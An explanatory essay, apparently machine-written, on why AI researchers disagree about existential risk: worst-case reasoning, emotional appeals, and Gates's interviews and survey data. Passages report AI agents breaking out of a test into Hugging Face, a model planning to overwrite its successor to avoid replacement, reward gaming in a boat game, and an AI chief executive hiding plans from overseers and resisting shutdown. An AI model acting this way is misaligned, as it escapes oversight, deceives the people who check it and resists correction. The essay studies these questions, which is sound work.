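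Late that year, Ng described an experiment in his newsletter. He gave GPT-4 a fake command for starting a nuclear war, presented as real, then asked it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that people cause them. He tried many wordings, and GPT-4 never used the command. This shows that training had given GPT-4 a strong tendency to avoid an obvious atrocity, but it is weak evidence of how agents would behave after training for long periods on hard tasks, when they meet less obvious temptations.

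By October 2026 Ng was listing publicity, impressing investors and blocking free competitors as business motives for promoting fear of AI. He also warned that companies would use "my rogue AI did it" as an excuse. If someone dents a wall with a hammer, he said, nobody blames the hammer. He is right that OpenAI should answer for what its agents did. But agents, unlike hammers, can choose what to do, and companies still need to be able to stop them, even if they are held responsible afterwards.

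Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who supervised Ng's doctorate, objects to talk of "superintelligence", which he regards as a science-fiction term that distracts from building things that work. He studies AI as part of economic systems made up of many people and machines. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked him about the Hugging Face attack. Jordan blamed bad engineering, saying that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He dismissed the companies' calls for a slowdown as theatre.

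Jordan says none of the steps in Hinton's argument is credible, but he doesn't describe the argument quite accurately. He says Hinton claims that we know how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. Hinton actually argues from the differences between digital networks and brains, above all that identical copies of a network can pool what they learn. Jordan has a stronger case when he doubts that this would lead to a machine that surpasses people at everything.

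### Explaining the split without the arguments

LeCun's view hasn't changed since he left Meta, although in 2023 his job there was the easiest explanation for it. Owen, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio while LeCun was still at Meta, reports Bengio's concern that executives like LeCun might be playing down the risk. Meta's position has since moved away from LeCun's. In November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. LeCun now has a new interest in his view, because AMI Labs needs investors who believe that language models will fall short. Bengio's laboratory also needs funders who share his view, in its case that ordinary AI agents are dangerous.

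A researcher's programme could shape his beliefs, but it could equally follow from them. LeCun published his plan for world models in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed and more than three years before he had a company to sell it. He may be building an alternative because he thinks language models are limited, just as Bengio is building a predictor without goals because he thinks agents are unsafe. LeCun did his postdoctoral work with Hinton, and Bengio did part of his with Jordan. Each now disagrees with his former mentor, so their training doesn't explain the split either.

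LeCun attributes the warnings to temperament. He says that the laboratories' followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into AI risk, suffer from "paranoia". Forlini notes that some laboratory staff have sought counselling over fears about their work. But people who came to believe that their work might kill everyone would be distressed even if they had not been anxious before. A critic could just as easily attribute LeCun's own "zero concerns" to temperament.

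The same is true of self-image. LeCun has reason to want his life's work to be good, so he could be accused of the motivated reasoning that Bengio sees in his own past. Jordan makes a similar charge against the young researchers who resign with warnings, saying that it lets them feel virtuous and important. Both charges may be accurate, but that would not change how dangerous AI is.

Bengio, who calls LeCun a friend, thinks people exaggerate their disagreement. According to Owen, he says they agree the risk is possible but differ over when it might arrive and whether industry can contain it. This account fits the 2019 debate, in which LeCun said it would be foolish to build a powerful machine without safeguards. It fits less well with LeCun's recent habit of calling AI takeover science fiction, though in Seoul he ruled out only a sudden one. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Bengio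 wants very strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, while LeCun expects engineers to produce that safety as they build.

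## Two ways to persuade: a small chance of disaster and an appeal to feeling

LeCun is not concerned about extinction, Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and neither can prove the other wrong. Researchers who warn of catastrophe therefore need ways to persuade people who doubt their estimates, and they mostly use two. One is the worst-case argument that even a small chance of immense, irreversible harm justifies precaution now. The other is an appeal to feelings such as fear or love for one's children.

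### What it means to be conservative

In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, also quotes his reason for being as careful with AI: if it takes over, "you don't get a second chance". Bengio told Wiblin that he could not sit and watch while there was even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying. He was explaining that he works on Scientist AI, even though it may not be ready in time, because he thinks it would be irrational not to try.

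Physicists had much the same argument in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just split the uranium atom, and Leo Szilard feared that each split would release neutrons that split more atoms, causing a chain reaction that could power a bomb. Enrico Fermi thought this was a remote possibility. By Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent wasn't remote if it meant they might die, and that he would be alarmed if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

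Szilard wanted physicists to keep their measurements secret so that Germany could not use them, and Fermi wanted to publish as usual. In a passage that Bengio quotes in his 2023 essay, Szilard explains that each thought he was being conservative, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that it would happen and preparing. Bengio credits the political scientist Allan Dafoe with the lesson that caution in research differs from caution in decisions. A careful decision-maker may have to act on a claim that a careful researcher would not make because the evidence can't support it.

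Szilard looks wise because a chain reaction was possible, and Fermi started one in Chicago in 1942. But if 10 per cent was a good estimate, the feared event doesn't happen in about nine of every ten such cases, and people rarely tell stories about those. Szilard's next precaution had consequences he hated. Fearing a German bomb, he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the United States built one and used it on Japan, although Szilard had petitioned against its use there.

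### Multiplying the chance by the harm

The worst-case argument has four premises: the chance of disaster is not negligible, the harm would be immense and irreversible, a precaution would lower the chance, and people can bear what they give up for it. The bus comparison makes the last two look obvious, because someone who stays on the pavement escapes the crash and loses perhaps half an hour. Nobody can avoid the risk from AI that way. Hinton left Google, but the companies carried on developing AI, and he faces the same risk as everyone else.

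Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that the disaster would kill them all:

expected lives saved = (risk before the policy − risk after it) × 8 billion

A policy that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 9 saves 80 million lives in expectation, meaning on average across many worlds with the same odds. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.1 per cent and think the same policy would cut it by a tenth, to 0.09 per cent. By her estimate the policy would still save 800,000 lives in expectation, more than malaria kills in a year.

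How much a policy reduces a risk can matter more than how large the risk is. Removing the sceptic's 0.1 per cent risk altogether would save an expected 8 million lives, while cutting a 10 per cent risk to 9.95 per cent would save 4 million. People who argue over p(doom) often don't ask how far a given policy would lower it, and there are far fewer estimates of that than of the risk itself.

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk by more than 6 million in 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If the policies in the first example each took a year, the cut from 10 to 9 per cent would be well above this threshold, while the sceptic's cut of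 0.01 points would be below it. The assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths is as much a guess as the risk, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later.

The multiplication also leaves out part of why irreversibility matters. The world can still go ahead after waiting a year and finding that the fear was groundless, but it can't go back if it goes ahead and the fear was right. This is a reason to wait for as long as researchers are learning something that would change the decision. Waiting does irreversible harm too, though, because people die during the delay.

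### "Not grounded on science"

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, attacked the first premise on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that Hinton's 10 per cent estimate was "not grounded on science", and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist had made it. He called the track record of people who predict doom "horrible". *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) adds that he thought the warnings irresponsible and brought up Hinton's mistake about radiologists.

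Hinton had already conceded part of this in August, when he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". According to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he also described his range as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. He responded to Huang in the Guardian interview by saying that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific. Geo News reports that he also argued that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed.

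If so, nobody can calculate that the risk is zero. Yet Huang put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero in a September interview, described in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. His claim is less extreme than it sounds because it only covers the period to 2030. Hinton's estimate covers decades, so the risk could be close to zero before 2030 and still reach 10 per cent later.

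Physicists once had the kind of evidence Huang asks for. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues calculated how fast burning nitrogen would lose energy and found that the fire would go out. Nobody has a comparable theory of how very capable AI would behave, so neither Huang nor Hinton can calculate the risk in this way.

Another weakness of Hinton's figure is that people attach it to different disasters. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he puts the chance that AI systems will take over at 10 to 20 per cent. Constantin reports the figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and Scribner reports it as the chance of societal collapse. The 80 million in the example applies only to a disaster that kills everybody, and a takeover might leave billions of people alive.

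The argument doesn't always need a precise number. In the interview Fortune quotes, Hinton said that the risk is very likely above 1 per cent and below 99, and that pretty much all experts could agree on that, though LeCun and Ng would not. An effective precaution that sacrifices little is worth taking even if the risk is much lower, but one that sacrifices a lot needs better evidence than a gut feeling. Under the assumptions used above, a ten-year halt would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the whole risk is 0.1 per cent, as some believe.

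Huang's complaint about track records is also hard to assess. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent over 30 years, both men would expect the first few years to pass without one, so a few quiet years shouldn't count against Hinton's estimate. But for decades, hardly anything short of a disaster could show whether the estimate was any good.

Hinton told NDTV that Huang has a large financial interest in fast progress because he wants to sell more chips. That is true, but Huang does accept precautions once a danger is evident. Discussing the attack on Hugging Face, he told Klein that if laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supports outside safety auditors. According to Dina, he says that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verifying its designs, whereas most AI laboratories put 80 per cent into capability. Like Szilard and Fermi,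 he and Hinton disagree mainly about how much to do before there is evidence of danger.

### Chances too small to count

Multiplying the chance of a disaster by its harm can lead to absurd conclusions. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but whatever odds Pascal names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the bargain look good. By the same calculation, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future lives counts as a thousand lives saved. Anyone who can describe a big enough disaster could then claim any amount of money and attention.

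Hinton's case does not depend on numbers like these. People act on 10 per cent chances all the time, and they insure their homes against fire even though the chance of one in a given year is lower than Bengio's 1 per cent. The objection does apply to anyone who says the argument holds however small the chance is, especially if they also count everybody who might ever live. Opposite dangers are then just as easy to imagine. For example, a delay might leave humanity without the AI that would have stopped an asteroid, and nobody can tell which of the two tiny probabilities is larger.

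A sensible limit is to act only on dangers that have a plausible mechanism and some evidence that parts of it occur. AI agents have already got around their controls and broken into another company, while the mugger can offer no comparable evidence. But taking over would require much more than cheating at a test, and this evidence doesn't show how likely the remaining steps are.

### The dangers of precaution

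Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule of avoiding risk forbids everything, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries risks. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed nuclear power stations and burned more coal instead. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

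A fixed limit such as Bengio's 1 per cent is open to the same criticism. In November 2001 the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, considered reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. He said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain. A government that follows this rule ignores the 99 per cent chance that the threat isn't real, as well as the downsides of its response. Bengio uses his figure more modestly in the interview with Wiblin, mainly to justify funding several lines of safety research at once. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, that research would have wasted money but done little other harm.

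Huang says the warnings themselves do damage, for instance by making young people so afraid AI will take their jobs that they don't go to college. He may be right that some will react this way, but his claim is also a prediction, and it concerns fear of unemployment more than fear of extinction.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry about AI, but he has since argued against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He calculates that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe, though he still favours a short pause just before full deployment.

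The bus and operation analogies lead to opposite advice because they assume different things about what happens to people who refuse. Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people already alive, so someone who cares more about the world her grandchildren will have than about living to 200 would wait longer.

### A boy and his blocks

Bengio often talks about his own family. He began his April 2025 TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), with a story about his son Patrick, aged three or four, playing with lettered blocks. They repeated the sound "pa" to each other until the boy suddenly read his own name. Bengio connects a child's growing abilities with human joy and asks the audience to imagine a world without that joy. He then describes playing with his new toy, ChatGPT, in January 2023 while his grandson played with the same old toys.

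The story of the blocks helps people grasp how bad a catastrophe would be, because most people can feel something about a boy reading his name, while few can about the number 8 billion. The worst-case argument needs a probability as well as an idea of the harm, and the story has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio offered evidence on that later in the talk. He described a study that found the length of the tasks AI can complete doubling every seven months, and an experiment in which a model read that it would be replaced and planned to overwrite its successor with its own code and weights.

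In an interview quoted by Fortune, Hinton said that the best way to understand the problem "emotionally" is to imagine owning a cute tiger cub, and that you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. Everyone knows that tigers grow up able to kill their owners, but sceptics dispute whether AI will become that dangerous, so the comparison assumes part of what Hinton has to show.

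NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* also quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that an alien mind we don't fully understand is terrifying "even without any concrete scenario". He is honestly describing a feeling, but showing that a particular scenario is unlikely will not remove a fear that doesn't depend on any scenario.

### When people ignore the odds

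Sunstein (2002) called it probability neglect when people focus so much on a frightening outcome that they hardly consider how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99 per cent chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18, much closer to what the odds would suggest. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) argued that part of this difference arises because people find it hard to put a price on a shock, so fear may not explain all of it.

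If people think about extinction as those students thought about the shock, an audience will react much the same whether Hinton says 10 per cent or 1 per cent. He can frighten people without having a good estimate, and a critic who shows that the true figure is lower won't reassure them much. Probability neglect can also work in the sceptics' favour. Someone who feels nothing when hearing about AI may treat a 10 per cent risk as if it were zero.

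Feelings can also change the estimate. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) had people read a short newspaper story about somebody's death and then judge how often people die of various causes. Those who had read a sad story gave higher estimates for many causes, including ones unrelated to the story. A listener moved by hearing about Bengio's family could therefore come to think catastrophe is more likely without having learned anything about its likelihood.

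This can cause deaths when it affects what people do. Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 2001 because people drove instead of flying. Driving was more dangerous, but people were used to it, and the attacks had made the danger of flying vivid.

### Fear works better with something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages, mostly about health, for decades. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. On average, the frightening messages had a greater effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was small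 but fairly consistent, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger and that it would work.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) think that advice about what to do is essential. They accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured what people actually did. In the few that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. The two analyses differ on what happens without such advice. Theirs had stricter criteria but covered fewer experiments. Both indicate that frightening people works better if they have something useful to do.

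In an early experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones (1965) gave students booklets about tetanus, some with alarming photographs. The more frightening booklet changed attitudes but did not get more students vaccinated. About 3 per cent of the students who read about the danger and where to get a vaccination went for one, compared with about 28 per cent of those who also received a campus map and help in planning when to go.

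Warnings about AI rarely give people clear steps to take. A member of the public can write to a politician or join a protest, but cannot easily see whether it makes any difference. Researchers have more options, since they can change their subject, refuse certain jobs or work on safety. In his TED talk, Bengio proposes his Scientist AI as the safer path mentioned in the title. It is also easier to persuade people to get a tetanus vaccine, because it protects the person who gets it. Slowing AI down would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to help, so each person has less reason to make the effort.

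### Climate messages and headlines about AI

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than tetanus is, because in both cases one person's action makes little difference and the worst harm lies in the future. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information online, and effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted.

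Gloomy facts about climate disaster, written to arouse negative emotions, increased sharing by 12.1 per cent, the most of any message. No intervention increased tree planting, and the gloomy message reduced it. Support for policies rose most, by 2.6 per cent, among people who wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the distant future, describing what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. The effects were mostly small and largely limited to people who weren't already sceptical.

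Bengio's stories about his son and grandson resemble the letter, and Coxon's alien resembles the gloomy message. If AI works like climate change, alarming images will spread further online, while thinking about a particular child will increase support for policy slightly more. But writing a letter is different from listening to someone else's family story. Most people also have a settled opinion about climate change, but fewer have one about superintelligence, so messages about AI may change more minds.

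For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three surveys. Some headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, some described harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

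This is good evidence that even a few headlines can raise concern, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi did not try to find out whether the concern lasts or leads anyone to write to a politician. We also can't tell from their headlines whether the claim or the fright raises concern, because a headline about extinction delivers both at once.

### What speaking out costs a scientist

Many scientists fear that campaigning will make people trust them less. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this by showing 1,235 Americans a Facebook post from an invented climate scientist. In different versions, he reported a finding, described the risks, urged action in general, or supported a particular policy. People found him about as credible when he asked for limits on carbon emissions from power stations as when he reported a finding. His credibility fell only when he recommended building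 more nuclear power stations. The public therefore seems to accept advocacy by scientists, though perhaps not for a policy it dislikes or doesn't expect from a climate scientist.

Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025) found a similar attitude in a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, about 52 per cent of whom agreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. Most Americans also tell pollsters that they want more regulation of AI, so Hinton and Bengio probably lose little public trust by asking for it. They might lose more by calling for a ban on superintelligence, if people came to see the ban as extreme.

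Taking sides between political parties is riskier. The scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and in a later study of about 4,000 Americans, Floyd Zhang (2023) showed some of them the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who saw it trusted Nature much less, and fewer of them wanted to read its information about Covid. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. Hinton ran the same risk when, as Constantin reports, he called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" in his Guardian interview. That remark probably made him less persuasive to the people he most needs to convince, since Trump's administration decides federal policy on AI.

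Admitting uncertainty seems to do less damage. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments in which 5,780 people read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly and trust in its source hardly at all. A vague statement that the true number could be higher or lower reduced trust more. By this evidence, Hinton would lose little trust by saying 10 to 20 per cent, but more by adding that it is a wild guess. However, the experiments used measured official statistics, and a range can make a gut feeling look more like a measurement than it is.

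Warnings that don't come true may make people less likely to believe later ones. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide, over many simulated winter nights, whether to pay for salting the roads after a forecast of freezing weather. People trusted the forecasts less and followed them less often when there had been many false alarms. They trusted them more and made better decisions when each forecast included the probability of freezing. A researcher who gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster should therefore be easier to believe after a decade without one than a researcher who said disaster was coming. However, nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way road crews can check a forecast of freezing weather by the next morning.

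All of these studies measured what the public thinks of scientists. They are little evidence of what other scientists think, which may matter more to a researcher who depends on colleagues for jobs, grants and good reviews.

### Numbers against stories

Researchers have compared the two approaches on other subjects. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and asked them to donate to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14. People who received both gave $1.43, which suggested that adding statistics weakens a story's effect. This became one of the best-known results in the field. But when Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, those who read about Rokia did not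 give more than those who read the statistics.

Saar Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled 15 studies that compared statistics with personal stories in messages about health. Statistics did more to change people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change what they intended to do, though people often fail to carry out their intentions. Bengio's case fits these findings only in part. Love for his children helped him to act, but he writes in his 2023 essay that understanding Russell's argument in 2019 had not changed his belief that AI research was on a good course.

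Nobody appears to have made this comparison for AI with the general public. A useful experiment would give everyone the same facts about AI, then give one group Hinton's bus example, another Bengio's example of his son, and a third both. Half of each group would also learn about an action they could take. The experimenters would ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is and how worried they are, then check some months later whether anyone had acted. The closest study is a reading test on 111 AI researchers, who are harder to persuade with an example like the bus.

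## Interviews with 97 researchers and a reading test with 111

In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented the case for existential risk to 97 AI researchers in individual interviews and asked what they thought of it. Hinton and Bengio are exceptional researchers, and their accounts of changing their minds are recollections. Gates could record how more ordinary researchers responded as they heard the argument, and ask them months later whether it had made any difference.

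According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Gates found the other five through recommendations. In *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022), a talk at Stanford, Gates explained that the invitation did not mention risk because doing so might have biased the sample. The group was young, with 38 PhD students and three full professors, and 87 of the 97 were men.

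### An AI in charge of a company

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do the work of a scientist or a chief executive, then presented two arguments about such a system and argued back when researchers objected.

The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked the researchers to imagine telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to express wishes like these in a mathematical form that a machine can optimise. In the talk, Gates gives a real example from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted a program that won races but rewarded it for points, so it learned to circle in a corner of the course collecting bonuses.

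The argument from instrumental incentives is that such a system will try to stop people from switching it off or limiting it. The AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If people approve its plans from a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever they would object to. The reasoning is the same as in Russell's coffee robot example.

### Instrumental convergence

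The memo example illustrates what safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will end up with many of the same subgoals. Nick Bostrom's list of these subgoals includes self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it. In a much simplified case, an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If nothing is known about its goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most:

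probability that staying on is best = 3/4

If staying on left 99 outcomes open, the probability would be 99 in 100. The agent doesn't need to value being on, because staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from.

The proof assumes an agent that plans perfectly and a goal drawn more or less at random. Developers don't choose goals at random, and a trained network may plan badly or have no single goal. Turner himself has cautioned against reading the theorem as a prediction about trained networks. The theorem explains why the worry is reasonable, but experiments are needed to find out how strongly real systems will show the tendency.

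### What the researchers objected to

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that AI of this kind would arrive one day, and 30 said that it would not. Nine of those 30 nevertheless estimated when it would arrive.

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 accepted it, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the argument from instrumental incentives accepted that one. Gates's team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, so these counts are generous. Since 58 people also called the alignment argument invalid at some point, at least 18 took both positions within the hour. In the talk, which covered 86 of the interviews, Gates reported that researchers were much less willing to accept the argument from instrumental incentives than the alignment argument. The final counts show no such gap, though the generous counting rule could hide one.

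Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often said that ordinary progress would solve the problem, or that companies would test their systems before releasing them. Others pointed out that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another. Gates replied that people share a biology and mostly have little power, while an advanced AI might be much stranger and more powerful. The most common objections to the instrumental incentives argument were that nobody would design a system's objective that way, and that people or other AI systems would oversee it. Some suggested not telling the system that people could switch it off. Gates thought the system would infer this from operating in a world where people switch machines off.

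Most of these objections are predictions that developers will be careful, and few are claims that the mechanism is impossible. Many researchers assumed that somebody else was already dealing with the problem. The objection about testing has looked weaker since 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Gates sympathised with the objection that nobody can foresee how future AI systems will fail until those systems are closer. A researcher who worried about alignment in the 1950s would have known nothing of deep learning and could have made little progress. This is a good reason to wait if advanced AI is 300 years away, but not if it is 20 years away.

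Seventeen researchers said misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and several people mentioned it.

### Five months later

At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take new action at work.

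Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the others. Respondents were not asked which way their beliefs had moved, so some may have come away with better objections, or simply with an interesting problem to think about. New action was more closely tied to agreement, since about nine of the 12 who reported it had accepted the argument.

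Gates's team had also asked 55 people, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were interested but had reservations, mostly that they would need to learn more or have a specific research question. None of the 13 later reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did report new action had all either said no or given no answer. This may be chance, since the numbers are small, but it is a reason not to treat polite interest as a sign of what somebody will do.

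Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 of them (41 per cent) said they had. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated, and made it a standard question only in later interviews. If none of the other 39 changed their minds, the share is 25 per cent. The answers were still informative, because those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

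The team admits other weaknesses. Gates chose some questions according to how interested a person seemed. One person classified most of the answers, the speakers' identities were not hidden during this work, and nobody checked the full set. The study also had no comparison group. Impressive new language and image models came out in April and May 2022, so some researchers would have become more concerned without an interview. Interviewing half of them later would have shown how many. The people who replied were also reporting on themselves to someone who had spent up to an hour trying to interest them in the subject.

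Even after allowing generously for all this, an hour's conversation probably affected some of these researchers. If all 12 reports of new action are accurate, about one in seven did something different at work. That is a respectable result for a single talk with a stranger. The format may have helped, since Gates could answer each person's objection.

### Which readings researchers prefer

Gates then ran a pilot study with another researcher, Collin Burns. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 28 researchers who had written conference papers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

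The readers liked four blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, best. Gates's own talk came next, followed by an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models. Work by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle. A lecture by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although people already worried about AI tend to like his work. The readers complained of too much philosophy, speculation and fear. They wanted evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers.

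This ranking shows what researchers like, which may differ from what persuades them. Nobody asked the readers whether they had changed their minds. One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment in the posts, and guessed that a typical reader would enjoy them and carry on as before.

The 28 readers also knew who had written each piece, so a respected name could have raised the score. Another commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to test this. Everybody went through the material in the same order, and Gates, whose own talk came second, had not yet paid them. The top two were close, with average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4, each uncertain by about 0.2.

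### Engineers and philosophers

Steinhardt's winning posts describe a divide that helps explain the complaints about philosophy. Researchers who take what he calls the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are small now but likely to grow. Those who take the philosophy approach ask what a very advanced system would be like, and they accept thought experiments about behavior that no current system is capable of. Instrumental convergence came from the philosophy approach, as did most of what Gates put to the 97 researchers.

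People on both sides can agree that machines with the wrong objective are a problem. An engineer believes this because of social-media feeds that recommend whatever keeps people clicking, and a philosopher because of arguments like Bostrom's. They disagree about which faults matter. The philosopher expects more data to fix most of a self-driving car's errors, and worries instead about tasks so far beyond human ability that nobody could supply the right data. Steinhardt writes that people who hold one view strongly tend to see the other as confused or irrelevant.

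He started out closer to the engineers' view but came to think that their own evidence undermines relying only on current systems. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he argues that machine-learning systems have repeatedly gained new kinds of ability just by getting bigger. He compares this to uranium, which starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. If AI works like that, the worst faults of future systems may not exist in today's even in a mild form, so people need thought experiments to imagine them. But he also thinks philosophers underestimate how much experimental findings carry over to later systems.

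A reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden change came from engineering, and asked for a case in which philosophy had predicted better. Steinhardt answered that both have strengths. He estimated that the field usually relies on 95 per cent experiment and 5 per cent philosophy, and said he would prefer closer to half and half. The reader's challenge is fair, and perhaps the best answer is Wiener's warning about machines that pursue a goal literally, which he published decades before the boat that went round in circles.

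The contrast also suggests that examples of alignment problems in current systems might persuade an engineer. Some researchers who told Gates they were not interested in alignment work said they would need such examples. There were few outside games in 2022, and there are more now.

### Two sets of beliefs

Severin Field, then on a research fellowship in Cambridge, used Gates's work to design the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of the interview transcripts, then turned them into statements for AI researchers to accept or reject. The invitation went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. People with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

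The averages below run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
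| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

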